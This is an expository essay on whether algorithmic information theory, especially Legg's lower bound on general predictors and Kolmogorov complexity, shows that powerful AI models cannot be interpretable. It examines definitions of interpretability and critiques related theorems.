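# Which complexity measure limits how interpretable a powerful AI model can be

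## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Interpretability research is the part of AI safety that tries to work out how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs well on a body of data, and nobody can simply look at them and see what the network has learned. Researchers disagree about whether networks will remain this opaque. Some think that opacity comes with capability, and a few think the question is already settled by algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that measures how complex an object is by the length of the programs that produce it.

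Their main evidence is a theorem about predictors, which are programs that read the start of a sequence and guess the next symbol. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be roughly that complex. If complex things are hard to understand, it seems to follow that powerful AI will be hard to understand. Whether it does depends almost entirely on what "complex" means, and the word has at least four precise meanings in this literature.

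### An exchange from 2025

The argument arose in September 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much informal work on AI safety appears. Thane Ruthenis, who researches the mathematical foundations of agents, had posted *Research Agenda* (2025). It proposed building a "world-model", a body of knowledge about how the world works that would be powerful enough to help make advanced AI safe but that people could still read. His standard for "easily interpretable" was fairly relaxed. The model should be in some symbolic language, and reading it should be about as hard as getting to know a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

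A commenter replied that a powerful model was unlikely to be interpretable, largely because of Legg's theorem. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that no computer can run, is completely general despite having a short definition. Computable predictors cannot be both general and simple in this way, so the commenter wrote that more capable ones must be more complicated. The commenter thought this would be true even if the world had a natural set of high-level concepts for a model to use, as Ruthenis hopes.

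Ruthenis answered that he knew of the result but had not studied it in depth. As he understood it, the theorem only implies that powerful predictors have high Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. He argued that an object can be complex in this sense without being "a monolithic, irreducibly complex mess". For example, Wikipedia's Kolmogorov complexity far exceeds what a person can hold in working memory, but people use it every day because they can look up the article they want without reading the rest.

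The Wikipedia example refutes the commenter's argument, since Wikipedia has high Kolmogorov complexity and people can still use it. But volunteers wrote Wikipedia for human readers, in human languages, and added titles, links and categories to help those readers find things. Training rewards a network for good predictions, whether or not anyone can find their way around the result. So the example leaves open whether the networks that AI companies train resemble an encyclopedia or a mess. Ruthenis has separate grounds for optimism about that, which concern how the world itself divides into parts.

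### What "interpretable" could mean

The dispute cannot be settled without a definition of "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that the word had no formal technical meaning and that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant. He distinguished three ways a model might be transparent.

The strictest is *simulatability*, which means that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Lipton suggests that, in practice, someone should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that answers differ by only several orders of magnitude. Large neural networks fall well outside that range. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion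 weights. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than 5,500 years for one pass through them.

Simulatability also has two versions, because a large model may need little work to make one prediction. Lipton's example is the decision tree, a model that classifies an input by putting it through a series of yes-or-no tests. A full tree with twenty levels of tests has about a million endpoints, too many for anyone to keep in mind, yet any single prediction takes only twenty tests, which a person can do by hand. Whether the tree is simulatable therefore depends on whether one measures the size of the model or the work per prediction. Lipton argues that decision trees, linear models and lists of rules are not inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

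*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns against taking such explanations at face value. In a linear model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

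*Algorithmic transparency* is about the learning procedure rather than the model it produces. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep learning had no comparable guarantee when Lipton wrote. He adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. This weakens any argument for trusting people over machines on the basis of transparency alone.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three properties, and keeps its decision trees simulatable by capping their depth. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can work through a neural network with ten weights by hand even if none of the weights has a meaning that can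 be put into words. An argument that a model cannot reach the lowest level would rule out all three only if the levels were nested; otherwise, each needs its own argument.

None of the three quite captures what Ruthenis had in mind with Wikipedia. Nobody can simulate it, and it has no real learning algorithm. Decomposability comes closest. But if someone cut Wikipedia into sentences, removed the titles and links, and shuffled the sentences, most of them would still make sense individually, while the encyclopedia would be nearly useless. It would have lost a fourth property, *navigability*, which means that a reader can find and understand the part that answers a question without reading the rest. *Research Agenda* has a similar requirement called "well-structured", a top-down hierarchy that lets a reader who has learned it go quickly to specific information. Navigability demands less than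 simulatability, since no one has to take in the whole, but in one respect it demands more than decomposability, since the parts must also be findable.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The other contested word has an exact definition. It relies on a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. An ordinary laptop is one, if we ignore its memory limits. We choose one such machine and write each object (a text, a picture, a file of weights) as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x and stop.

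The Python command print("01" * 500000) produces a million-symbol string that repeats 01 from start to end. The command is twenty characters long, or 160 bits at eight bits per character, so the string's K is at most 160 on a machine that runs Python. Making the string a thousand times longer adds only three characters to the command, which raises this upper bound by just 24 bits.

A typical record of a million fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, has no description much shorter than itself. A program can contain the whole list and print it, so K is at most a million bits plus a little overhead. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^20, or about a million, has a program that saves more than twenty bits.

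The definition mentions a particular machine, and it would be awkward if the choice made a real difference. It makes a bounded one. Suppose K₁ is complexity measured on one universal machine and K₂ on another. Since the first machine is universal, someone can write an interpreter for it, a program of some fixed length c that lets it run the second machine's programs. Put the interpreter in front of the second machine's shortest program for x, and the first machine prints x as well. Hence

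K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c, for every string x,

and the same reasoning works in the other direction with another constant. The important point is that c depends on the two machines and not on x. For very short strings the constant can swamp everything else, and statements about their exact complexity mean little. For an object the size of a large AI model it hardly matters. An interpreter for a common programming language takes up a few megabytes, while GPT-3's weights, at sixteen bits each, take up 350 gigabytes.

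Ruthenis cites this fact to support the claim that translating a model into a language people can read would add only a fixed overhead. That is right about program length, but the translation that the proof provides is just the old program with an interpreter added at the front. A researcher who couldn't understand a file of weights won't understand the same file with some Python above it. Ruthenis also argues that the shortest translation would be readable, and the claim that people could understand the translated model depends on that further argument.

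### The halting problem, and why nobody can compute K

K has a second peculiarity, which comes from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Running a program and waiting will reveal that it stops, if it does, but a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide the question in all cases. If such a program, H, existed, it would be easy to write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's answer states. H's answer is then wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is right in all cases, so H cannot exist.

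This rules out finding K(x) by running every program in order of length until one prints x. Some of the shorter programs will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print x. No other method can compute K for every string either. Suppose a program could. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds ten billion bits. The second program would be perhaps a few million bits long, including the part that computes K, which contradicts the fact that any program printing that string must be longer than ten billion bits.

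K can be estimated only from above. Any file compressor gives an upper bound, because the compressed file and the decompression program together describe the original, so K is at most their combined length. Compressors never give a lower bound, because there may always be a shorter description that nobody has found. So researchers cannot measure a particular AI model's K and report that it is high. To show that capable models are complex in this sense, they need a proof that covers a whole class of models at once, which is the kind of result Legg supplied.

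### Four objects that a claim could be about

Even with these definitions, the claim "AI models are complex" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the complexity of at least four things: the learning algorithm, the weights it produces, the function those weights compute, and the training data.

The learning algorithm is usually short. Cole Wyeth's post *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which the commenter cited in the exchange with Ruthenis, describes the algorithms for training and running a transformer, the network design behind most language models, as "not actually very complicated", though Wyeth would not call them elegant either. A trained language model is highly complicated, but a short program can produce a complicated object. The simplest learner, a program that stores whatever it reads, takes only a line or two of code. After it reads a million coin flips, its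 memory has a K of about a million bits, since anyone could recover the flips from it, and almost all of those bits came from the data rather than the program.

Real learning algorithms do not keep everything, but the accounting is the same. To reproduce a network's weights exactly, it is enough to have the learning algorithm, the training data and the random choices made during training, such as the starting values. So, up to a small overhead,

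K(weights) ≤ K(algorithm) + K(data) + K(random choices).

A short algorithm can therefore produce weights with an enormous K if the data or the random choices contain enough information. The size of the weights file sets only an upper limit on K, so a huge file can still have a tiny K. For example, training a network of GPT-3's size on nothing but 010101, with starting values from an ordinary pseudo-random number generator, would produce 350 gigabytes of numbers that look like noise, but a short program could regenerate all of them.

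The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* illustrates this with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate fractal. The whole set has a short description because it comes from a very simple equation. Describing one particular swirl takes more bits because the description must also specify where to look. Similarly, a learning algorithm is a compact description of everything it might learn, and a trained model is one of those possibilities. The training data supply most of the information needed to specify which one.

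The function a network computes is also distinct from its weights, because two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. In a layer of a thousand interchangeable units, for example, reordering the units along with their connections doesn't change the network's behaviour. Specifying one of the possible orderings takes about 8,500 bits, so the weights can contain that much information that has no effect on what the network does. If the complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, it can be far below that of the weights but at most slightly above, since the weights plus the code to run them are one such program. A lower bound on the function's complexity therefore applies almost unchanged to the weights, but a lower bound on the weights' complexity doesn't constrain the function, which might have a simpler implementation that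 training failed to find.

These objects are easy to confuse, and the senses of "interpretable" do not all apply to the same one. Algorithmic transparency is about the learning algorithm, while simulatability and decomposability, as people usually discuss them, are about the trained model. Legg's theorem is about predictors, and it is not obvious which object counts as one. A learning algorithm looks like a predictor because it reads a sequence and improves its guesses. Wyeth prefers to apply the theorem to the trained model, arguing that nobody cares how well a transformer performs during training and that the finished model still learns from the text it is given in use. That choice may be the better one for this dispute, but an argument has a gap if its lower bound applies to one object and its claims about understanding apply to another.

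### What an impossibility argument needs

To show that powerful models cannot be interpretable, we would have to establish two things. The first is a lower bound showing that, on some measure of complexity applied to one of the four objects, every model above a certain level of capability scores at least so high. The second is a reason why a high score on that measure prevents a human reader from interpreting the model. That reason has to specify which sense of "interpretable" it concerns and what help the reader may have, because a team with good software and years to work might understand a model that a person alone with a pencil could not.

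The commenter's case against Ruthenis has a candidate for the lower bound, with K as the measure, but it doesn't explain why a high K would make a model hard to interpret. The explanation is easy if "interpretable" means simulatable in the sense that depends on size. If even the shortest description of a model runs to billions of bits, nobody can contemplate the whole model at once. Ruthenis conceded as much when he granted that Wikipedia does not fit into working memory. But a high K doesn't rule out simulatability in the sense that depends on the work per prediction, since a decision tree with a million arbitrary endpoints has a high K and takes twenty steps to use. It doesn't rule out navigability either, since Wikipedia has a high K and people can find their way around it. To get from Legg's theorem to the conclusion that people will be unable to find their way around powerful models,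 a pessimist must either explain what it is about trained networks, beyond a high K, that would keep readers lost, or choose a measure that tracks the reader's difficulty more closely and prove the lower bound for that measure.

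## Legg's proof that general predictors must be complex

The lower bound in the commenter's argument comes from a proof less than a page long. People who cite Legg's paper rarely mention its other results, several of which weaken the case that powerful models must be hard to interpret.

### An ideal that no computer can run

Legg started from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every program as a hypothesis about what is producing a sequence. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. The programs must come from a code in which these weights add up to no more than 1. In the simplest version, each possible next symbol is scored by the total weight of the programs that predict it, counting only programs that have matched every symbol so far.

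This rule makes few mistakes. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence. Each time the vote goes wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining voting weight drop out, so the weight left after k mistakes is at most 2^−k. The remaining weight always includes the 2^−1000 that belongs to the true program, so the rule makes at most 1,000 mistakes. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives a general version that also covers partly random sequences. The total expected error is at most log(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the hypothesis that generates the data.

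The vote can't be computed. Some programs stop printing but keep running, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether such a program will ever print another symbol. We can approximate the vote by running the programs for longer and longer, but as Legg and colleagues point out, we have no information about how good the current approximation is.

A usable approximation of a universal predictor would not itself be universal, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*. Anyone who wants a prediction has to decide when to stop approximating. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which cannot be universal. If no program can make it, people cannot carry out the method either. Sterkenburg traces this conflict to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1963 that no method could both be computable and eventually detect every computable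 pattern. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

Legg asked whether some short, elegant program could learn all the simple computable sequences, even if no program can learn every computable sequence.

### What counts as learning a sequence

The sequences in the proof are infinite strings of zeros and ones. The K of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Given any finite string, a predictor must guess 0 or 1 in a finite time, even if that string never comes up. A predictor's K is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses, so the proof is about the complexity of a function. As we saw, a lower bound on a function's complexity applies almost unchanged to the weights of any network that computes it.

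A predictor p *learns to predict* a sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some point m from which it is always right:

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

This means the predictor makes only finitely many errors. The point m can be arbitrarily late, and nobody needs to be able to tell when the predictor has reached it. A predictor counts as having learned the sequence even if it makes a trillion errors first, but not if it keeps making errors forever, even if it is right 99.9% of the time. Predictors also have unlimited time, memory and data.

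Legg's lower bound shows that general predictors must be complex even with unlimited resources, which makes it a stronger result. But it requires predictors to eventually become perfect, and nobody holds real models to that standard, so the bound is less relevant to AI.

Let Cₙ be the class of all sequences whose K is at most n. How short can a predictor be if it learns every sequence in Cₙ?

### Turning a predictor against itself

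Given any predictor, we can build a sequence that it always predicts wrongly by making each symbol the opposite of what it predicts from the symbols so far. The first symbol is the opposite of what it predicts before receiving any input.

Take the predictor "repeat the last symbol", and suppose that it guesses 0 at the start.

| Sequence so far | Guess | Symbol we write |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
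| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1010…, one of the simplest sequences, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. The predictor "repeat the symbol before last", with a guess of 0 for the first two symbols, gets only one symbol of 1010… wrong. But the same procedure, applied to this new predictor, produces 11001100…, and the new predictor gets every symbol of that sequence wrong. However much we improve the predictor, we can build another sequence that it always gets wrong.

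The defeating sequence is never much more complex than the predictor. To print it, we need the shortest program for the predictor and a few extra lines that feed it the sequence so far, flip its guess and repeat. The extra lines are the same for every predictor, so if ω is the sequence that defeats p,

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c does not depend on p.

The same limit applies to predictors that output probabilities. We can build a sequence by estimating the probability that the predictor gives to each symbol and writing down the less likely one. The predictor will then do no better than random guessing. Legg credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with a similar, earlier observation. In 1985, Dawid noted that every statistical forecasting system has sequences on which its probabilities are badly calibrated, and that a system for a whole family of distributions must be more complex than a system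 for any one of them. Legg added a measure of complexity in bits, whereas Dawid did not use a precise measure or ask how complex the troublesome sequences were.

### The lower bound

The result that people cite, Theorem 4.3, now needs only a few lines. Suppose that p learns every sequence in Cₙ, and let ω be the sequence that defeats it. Since p does not learn ω, the sequence cannot be in Cₙ, so K(ω) is greater than n. But K(ω) is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

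K(p) > n − c.

The constant is small because it covers little more than a loop and a negation. So a predictor that learns every sequence with a K of up to a million bits must itself have a K of nearly a million bits.

Legg's proof depends on the requirement that a predictor learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Most language models read a fixed number of the most recent symbols. Suppose that such a model always outputs its likeliest guess, that its weights no longer change, and that it predicts some sequence correctly from a certain point on. Only finitely many strings fit into its window, so one of them eventually recurs after that point. The model then makes the same guesses as before, and since those guesses are right, the sequence repeats. The model can therefore learn, in Legg's sense, only sequences that eventually repeat, which excludes 1010010001…, where the runs of zeros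 keep getting longer, even though a line of Python can print that sequence.

The model therefore learns all of Cₙ only when n is smaller than the length of that line, which is a few hundred bits at most. So the theorem gives a lower bound of at most a few hundred bits on the model's complexity, however capable the model is. The same argument covers any system with a fixed amount of memory. This is a problem for Wyeth's proposal to apply the theorem to the trained model rather than the learning algorithm. The theorem does not show that a large language model has a K of billions of bits, though it may well have one.

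### A predictor that meets the bound

Legg also showed that the bound is almost exact by describing a predictor that learns all of Cₙ and is barely longer than n bits. It stores one number, h, which is the number of programs of length n or less that print symbols forever. After reading k symbols of a sequence, the predictor does the following.

1. It runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have printed at least k + 1 symbols.
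2. It discards those whose first k symbols differ from the sequence so far.
3. It outputs symbol k + 1 of whichever remaining program comes first in a fixed order, or a default symbol if none remains.

The first step needs h because a program that has printed too little may just be slow, or it may never print anything more. The predictor uses h to determine when it has waited long enough.

Suppose there are only four programs. A prints 0101… for ever, B prints 0000… for ever, C prints 01011 and stops, and D never prints anything, so h is 2. The predictor has read 01 and is waiting for two programs to print three symbols. If A is slow, the first two may be B and C, and the predictor may rely on C, which will eventually be wrong. Once the predictor has read five symbols, it waits for two programs to print a sixth. C has stopped by then, so the two must be A and B, and the predictor can tell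 their sequences apart.

The same thing happens for any n, though it may take much longer. Only finitely many programs of length n or less stop printing, so beyond some point the h programs that print enough symbols are exactly those that print forever. Any of these that prints the wrong sequence will differ from the right one after finitely many symbols, and once they all have, the predictor makes no more errors.

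As for its size, there are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of length n or less, so h fits into n + 1 bits. Another 2 log₂(n+1) bits are enough to mark where the number ends, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. So

K(p) < n + 1 + 2 log₂(n+1) + c.

For n = 1,000,000 this comes to about 1,000,041 bits plus the constant.

Up to the constants and the logarithmic term, no general predictor can be simpler than this one, yet it is easy to explain. The procedure has three steps, and one sentence is enough to say what h means. Almost all of the complexity is in the digits of h. Nobody could compress them much, because a much shorter description of h would give a shorter predictor than the theorem allows. Sophistication measures only the structured part of a description, so it would exclude nearly all of these digits.

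This predictor is a counterexample to the claim that any predictor general enough to satisfy the theorem must be incomprehensible. However, nobody could work through its calculations by hand, and trained networks may look nothing like it.

### Single sequences and whole classes

A predictor can be simpler than the sequence it predicts, although people often summarise the theorem as saying otherwise. Legg gives an example before he reaches the main theorem. A sequence of a million coin flips followed by zeros for ever has a K of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes only finitely many errors on it. The same predictor would still learn the sequence if there were a trillion coin flips.

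In case this looks like a loophole in the definition of learning, the paper gives a second example, in which a block of a million coin flips repeats forever. A suitable predictor looks for the shortest block whose repetition fits everything it has read, and continues the pattern. This takes a few lines of code and works for any block of any length. The predictor makes errors until it has read enough of the sequence to identify the block, and none after that. It doesn't need to contain the million bits because it can get them from the data.

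Legg uses such cases to define another measure of a sequence's complexity, the length of the shortest predictor that learns it. This length can't exceed K by more than a constant, because a program that prints a sequence can also serve as its predictor. But it can be far smaller than K, as with the repeated block, where it is a small constant and K is about a million bits.

Some single sequences require complex predictors. To build one, Legg takes all the predictors shorter than n bits and adds a new one that copies the guess of whichever has made the fewest errors so far. Each term of the sequence is chosen to differ from the new predictor's guess, so the predictor with the fewest errors is wrong at every step. Because there are only finitely many predictors shorter than n bits, all of their error counts grow without limit, and none of them learns the sequence. The sequence's K is only slightly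 more than n, since a program that prints it needs little beyond a count of how many programs shorter than n bits are valid predictors.

According to Legg, such a sequence is hard to predict because the predictor needs special information that it cannot learn by observing the sequence. The theorem is therefore about what a predictor must contain before it sees any data. The complexity that worries people about large AI models is different. A language model's knowledge of chemistry or French grammar came from its training data, much as the predictor above gets its block from the sequence.

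### Only extremely slow sequences force complexity

The sequences that require complex predictors are all slow to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence that some program can print in fewer than 2^n steps for the nth symbol, from some point on.

After reading n symbols, this predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches the sequence so far and continues for at least one more symbol, then uses the first of these in a fixed order. Suppose a program q prints the sequence within the time limit. Once n is larger than the length of q, every search includes q and runs it for long enough. Only finitely many programs come before q in the order, and each of them eventually prints a wrong symbol, stops printing, or keeps printing the right sequence. A program that keeps printing the right sequence gives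 correct predictions whenever the predictor uses it. The predictor therefore makes only finitely many errors.

A limit of 2^n steps allows about 10^90 steps for the 300th symbol, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Any sequence that a real computer could keep printing at a steady rate falls well within this limit. Legg adds that we could replace 2^n with 2^(2^n) or another computable function that grows even faster. A sequence that forces predictors to be complex must take longer to compute than any such limit allows, so computing it is practically impossible.

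This is a serious problem for the pessimistic argument. If we ignore running time, as the theorem does, one short program can learn every sequence anyone will ever have a practical reason to predict, so more capable predictors would not need to be more complex.

That program would be far too slow to use, however. After only 100 symbols, it would be running about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, more than 10^60 steps in total. A similar trade-off appears in older work on predicting functions. In *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, Podnieks (1977) considers strategies that take any list of functions and predict the nth one with at most log₂(n) errors, roughly the number of bits needed to specify n. He proved that these strategies need doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^(cm)) steps for the mth prediction.

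So if practical predictors do have to be complex, it must be because they have limited time or data. That may well be true, but proving it takes a different theorem. Legg considered limiting how long the sequences take to compute, but noted that unless we also limit the predictors, the problem is trivial because the short program learns every such sequence. He suggested limiting both and asking how quickly a predictor learns, but warned that this would be much harder to analyze.

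Legg pointed out that the proof of the lower bound is not specific to K. It works for any measure of complexity under which flipping one output bit adds little complexity, including measures that count running time or memory. The proof requires only that the defeating sequence score hardly any higher than the predictor. This is consistent with the result about slow sequences. On a measure that counts running time, the short predictor has a very high complexity score. The sequence that defeats it is also slow to compute, because printing each symbol means running the predictor, so it lies outside the set of sequences that the predictor learns.

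The remark gives pessimists a way to get a lower bound for other measures. For logical depth, for example, which is roughly how long a short description takes to run, they would need to check that flipping every guess leaves the depth nearly unchanged.

### What mathematics cannot certify

Legg's last result, Theorem 7.1, limits what we can prove about predictors. For every n, there are predictors that learn every sequence in Cₙ. But for any formal system F (a set of axioms and rules of proof, such as the standard axioms of set theory), there is some number m such that, for every n greater than m, we cannot use F to prove that any particular program is one of these predictors.

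The proof is by contradiction. Let n be a million, and consider a program that searches the proofs in F in order until it finds a proof that some predictor p learns every sequence in Cₙ. It then prints p and stops. The program contains the axioms and rules of F, some code for going through proofs, and the number n, which takes about twenty bits to write down. Suppose this comes to 10,000 bits. If the search succeeds, the program prints p, so K(p) is at most about 10,000 bits. But the lower bound requires K(p) to be nearly a million bits. Hence the search never succeeds, and F contains no such proof.

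The argument also assumes that whatever F proves about predictors is true. Legg requires only that F be consistent, which is a weaker condition. The difference doesn't matter much in practice, since few mathematicians think the usual axioms prove falsehoods about programs.

Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, although he gives no calculation. A thousand bits is the length of a 125-character message, so the limit would apply even at very modest levels of generality. He concludes that we cannot use mathematics to find any such predictor once n is large enough. He extends the claim to reinforcement learners, programs that learn to act by trial and error, because they must predict their rewards.

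That conclusion is too strong. The three-step predictor is one of these algorithms, and Legg found it using mathematics, except for the value of h. Using ordinary mathematics, we can prove that the predictor learns all of Cₙ if h is the correct count, but for large n we can't prove that any particular value of h is correct. If h is one too high, the predictor will eventually wait forever in its first step. If h is one too low, it will stop waiting before the slowest program has printed enough, and it may never learn that program's sequence. The theorem limits our ability to certify the predictor, but we can still explain how it works, much as a person can understand exactly how a combination lock works without knowing the combination.

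Legg modelled his proof on an earlier theorem about K, and philosophers have criticised a similar reading of that theorem. The theorem, from the 1970s, states that every formal system has a limit c such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its K is greater than c. Chaitin, who discovered it, took it to show in *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982) that a theorem cannot contain more information than the axioms behind it. In his metaphor, nobody can derive a "twenty-pound theorem" from "ten pounds of axioms". Van Lambalgen discussed this interpretation critically in *Algorithmic information theory* (1989). Raatikainen attacked it more thoroughly in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), which accepts the theorem but argues that Chaitin's interpretation is false.

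Raatikainen's simplest objection is that the complexity of a set of axioms does not measure how much they can prove. A long, random list of equations such as 7 = 7 and 52 = 52 is very complex, but every equation on it follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself. The limit c does not measure a theory's strength either. Raatikainen shows how to number programs so that c is zero for every sound theory, from very weak arithmetic to full set theory, or so that c is as large as we like.

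He admits that these numberings are bizarre, but his other argument doesn't need them. Under any numbering, c depends on the first program that runs forever without the theory being able to prove it. If we take a very weak theory of arithmetic and add the right finite list of true statements that certain programs never stop, its c will be higher than that of second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, even though the weak theory still proves hardly any mathematics. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) considers a new strategy for vindicating Chaitin's claims, based on later refinements of the theorem.

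If Raatikainen is right, we should be equally wary of treating m as the point at which predictors become too complicated for mathematics. Legg accepts that the exact value of m depends on the formal system and the machine. More importantly, the theorem is only about guarantees that cover every sequence in Cₙ. Someone who asks why a model refused a loan application or where it stores chemical facts is not asking for such a guarantee.

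Legg also makes the broader claim that highly complex theories of prediction will be very difficult to analyse, "if not practically impossible". The pessimistic argument depends on this step, but he introduces it with "naturally" and offers no proof. As a general claim about things with a high K, it is wrong. A table of a million coin flips has a K of about a million bits, yet it is trivial to prove that a program that looks up the 500th entry will return it.

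## Kolmogorov complexity as a bound on explanations

Legg's theorem is about predictors, so a pessimist still has to explain why people could not understand a complex predictor. Another version of the argument avoids that step by applying Kolmogorov complexity to explanations instead. If every accurate explanation of a model must be long, and people can only follow short ones, then nobody can follow an accurate explanation, even if the model is well organized inside. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) develops this argument and derives from it a theorem about what governments can require of AI companies.

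### Explanations as simpler functions

Rao treats an AI system as a function f that turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is another function, g, that approximates f and that people find interpretable. Rao counts g as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), is at most a chosen threshold of k bits. The error of an explanation is the distance between its outputs and the model's, either averaged over the inputs that occur in practice or taken as the maximum over all possible inputs.

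For example, suppose a bank's model approves or refuses loans using forty facts about each applicant. The rule "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income" is an explanation in this sense if it usually gives the same decisions as the model. But the rule may tell us nothing about how the model reaches those decisions, so the definition covers only part of what people want from an explanation.

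Two of Rao's results follow immediately from the definition of K. The first is that an explanation with no error needs exactly K(f) bits. The second, the *complexity gap theorem*, states that if g is simpler than f, they give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise f and g would be the same function, and K(f) would equal K(g).

The proof is correct, but it doesn't use any facts about AI, learning or human readers, and it applies equally well to a telephone directory. It also guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input. A model that classifies images of 1,000 black or white pixels has 2^1000 possible inputs, or about 10^301. An explanation could match the model on all but one of them without violating the theorem.

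### How large the error must be

Rao then tries to show that the error must be substantial. The next theorem states that if k is less than K(f), the worst-case error of any k-bit explanation is at least the smallest distance between one of f's outputs and some other possible output. For a model that answers yes or no, that distance is 1, so the theorem adds nothing to the earlier result that the explanation is wrong somewhere. For a model whose output can be any real number, the smallest distance is zero, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least zero. In both cases, the bound doesn't depend on how far k falls below K(f).

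Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have a non-zero average error. That is false if some inputs never occur. For example, the bank's model might give arbitrary answers for applicants older than 200, which alone might make K(f) enormous. A short explanation that ignores such applicants could still have an average error of zero.

Rao's much stronger theorem about random functions is false. It concerns a function that assigns yes or no to each string of n bits by a coin flip. Rao claims that, almost certainly, every explanation shorter than about 2^n − n bits gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. For n = 20, the full table of answers has 1,048,576 bits, so the claim covers explanations of up to roughly 1,048,556 bits. But a program can store the first 60% of the table in about 629,000 bits and answer "no" to everything else. It will get about half of the remaining 40% wrong,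 for an overall error rate of about 20%, below the claimed minimum of 25%.

The mistake is near the end of the proof. Rao correctly shows that any one explanation has a chance of at most e^(−2^n/8), or about 2^(−0.18 × 2^n), of getting three-quarters of the inputs right. The proof then multiplies this by the number of available explanations, which is less than 2^(k+1). The product is tiny only if k is below about 0.18 × 2^n, but Rao allows k to be almost 2^n. With k limited to the lower value, the theorem covers explanations of up to about 189,000 bits in the example.

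Some functions have no short explanation that is even roughly right. A trained model might contain something similar if it has memorised arbitrary facts, such as telephone numbers. But when outputs follow no pattern, old cases give a learner no information about new ones. A model that does well on new cases must have found patterns that a random function lacks.

### Inputs with many variables

Rao also argues that explanations grow exponentially with the number of input variables, which would make models that process thousands of words or pixels much harder to explain. The argument concerns *Lipschitz* functions, whose output changes by at most some constant L times the distance between two inputs. We can explain such a function by dividing the input space into a grid of small boxes and giving one value for each box. If L is 1, each variable runs from 0 to 1, and we allow an error of 0.1,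 we need 64 boxes for two variables and about a trillion for ten.

This shows that a trillion values are enough, but not that we need that many. A function that always outputs 5 is also Lipschitz, and a single value explains it no matter how many variables it has.

Rao tries to fill the gap with a lower bound, under which the error of a k-bit explanation is at least on the order of L × 2^(−k/d), where d is the number of variables. The function that always outputs 5 is a counterexample to this as well, because its one-value explanation has no error. The Lipschitz condition limits how much f can vary, but the proof assumes that f does vary that much. Even if the bound were correct, it would not support the claim about exponential growth. Solving it for k gives roughly d × log₂(L/δ), where δ is the permitted error. This grows only linearly with d, and comes to about 33 bits for ten variables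 in the example.

A correct version of the bound exists for the hardest functions. The space of ten variables can be divided into 5^10 boxes, about ten million, with a small bump in the middle of each that points up or down. If the bumps are as high as the Lipschitz condition allows, an explanation with an error below 0.1 can fit only one pattern of ups and downs. There are about 2^10,000,000 patterns, so most need an explanation of nearly ten million bits.

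To use this result, a pessimist would have to show that trained networks resemble random patterns of bumps. Another of Rao's theorems gives some reason to doubt that they do. For smooth functions, if the inputs that occur in practice lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the exponent is the dimension of that surface. With 1,000 variables and a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. The theorem gives only an upper bound, but that is the kind of bound an optimist needs.

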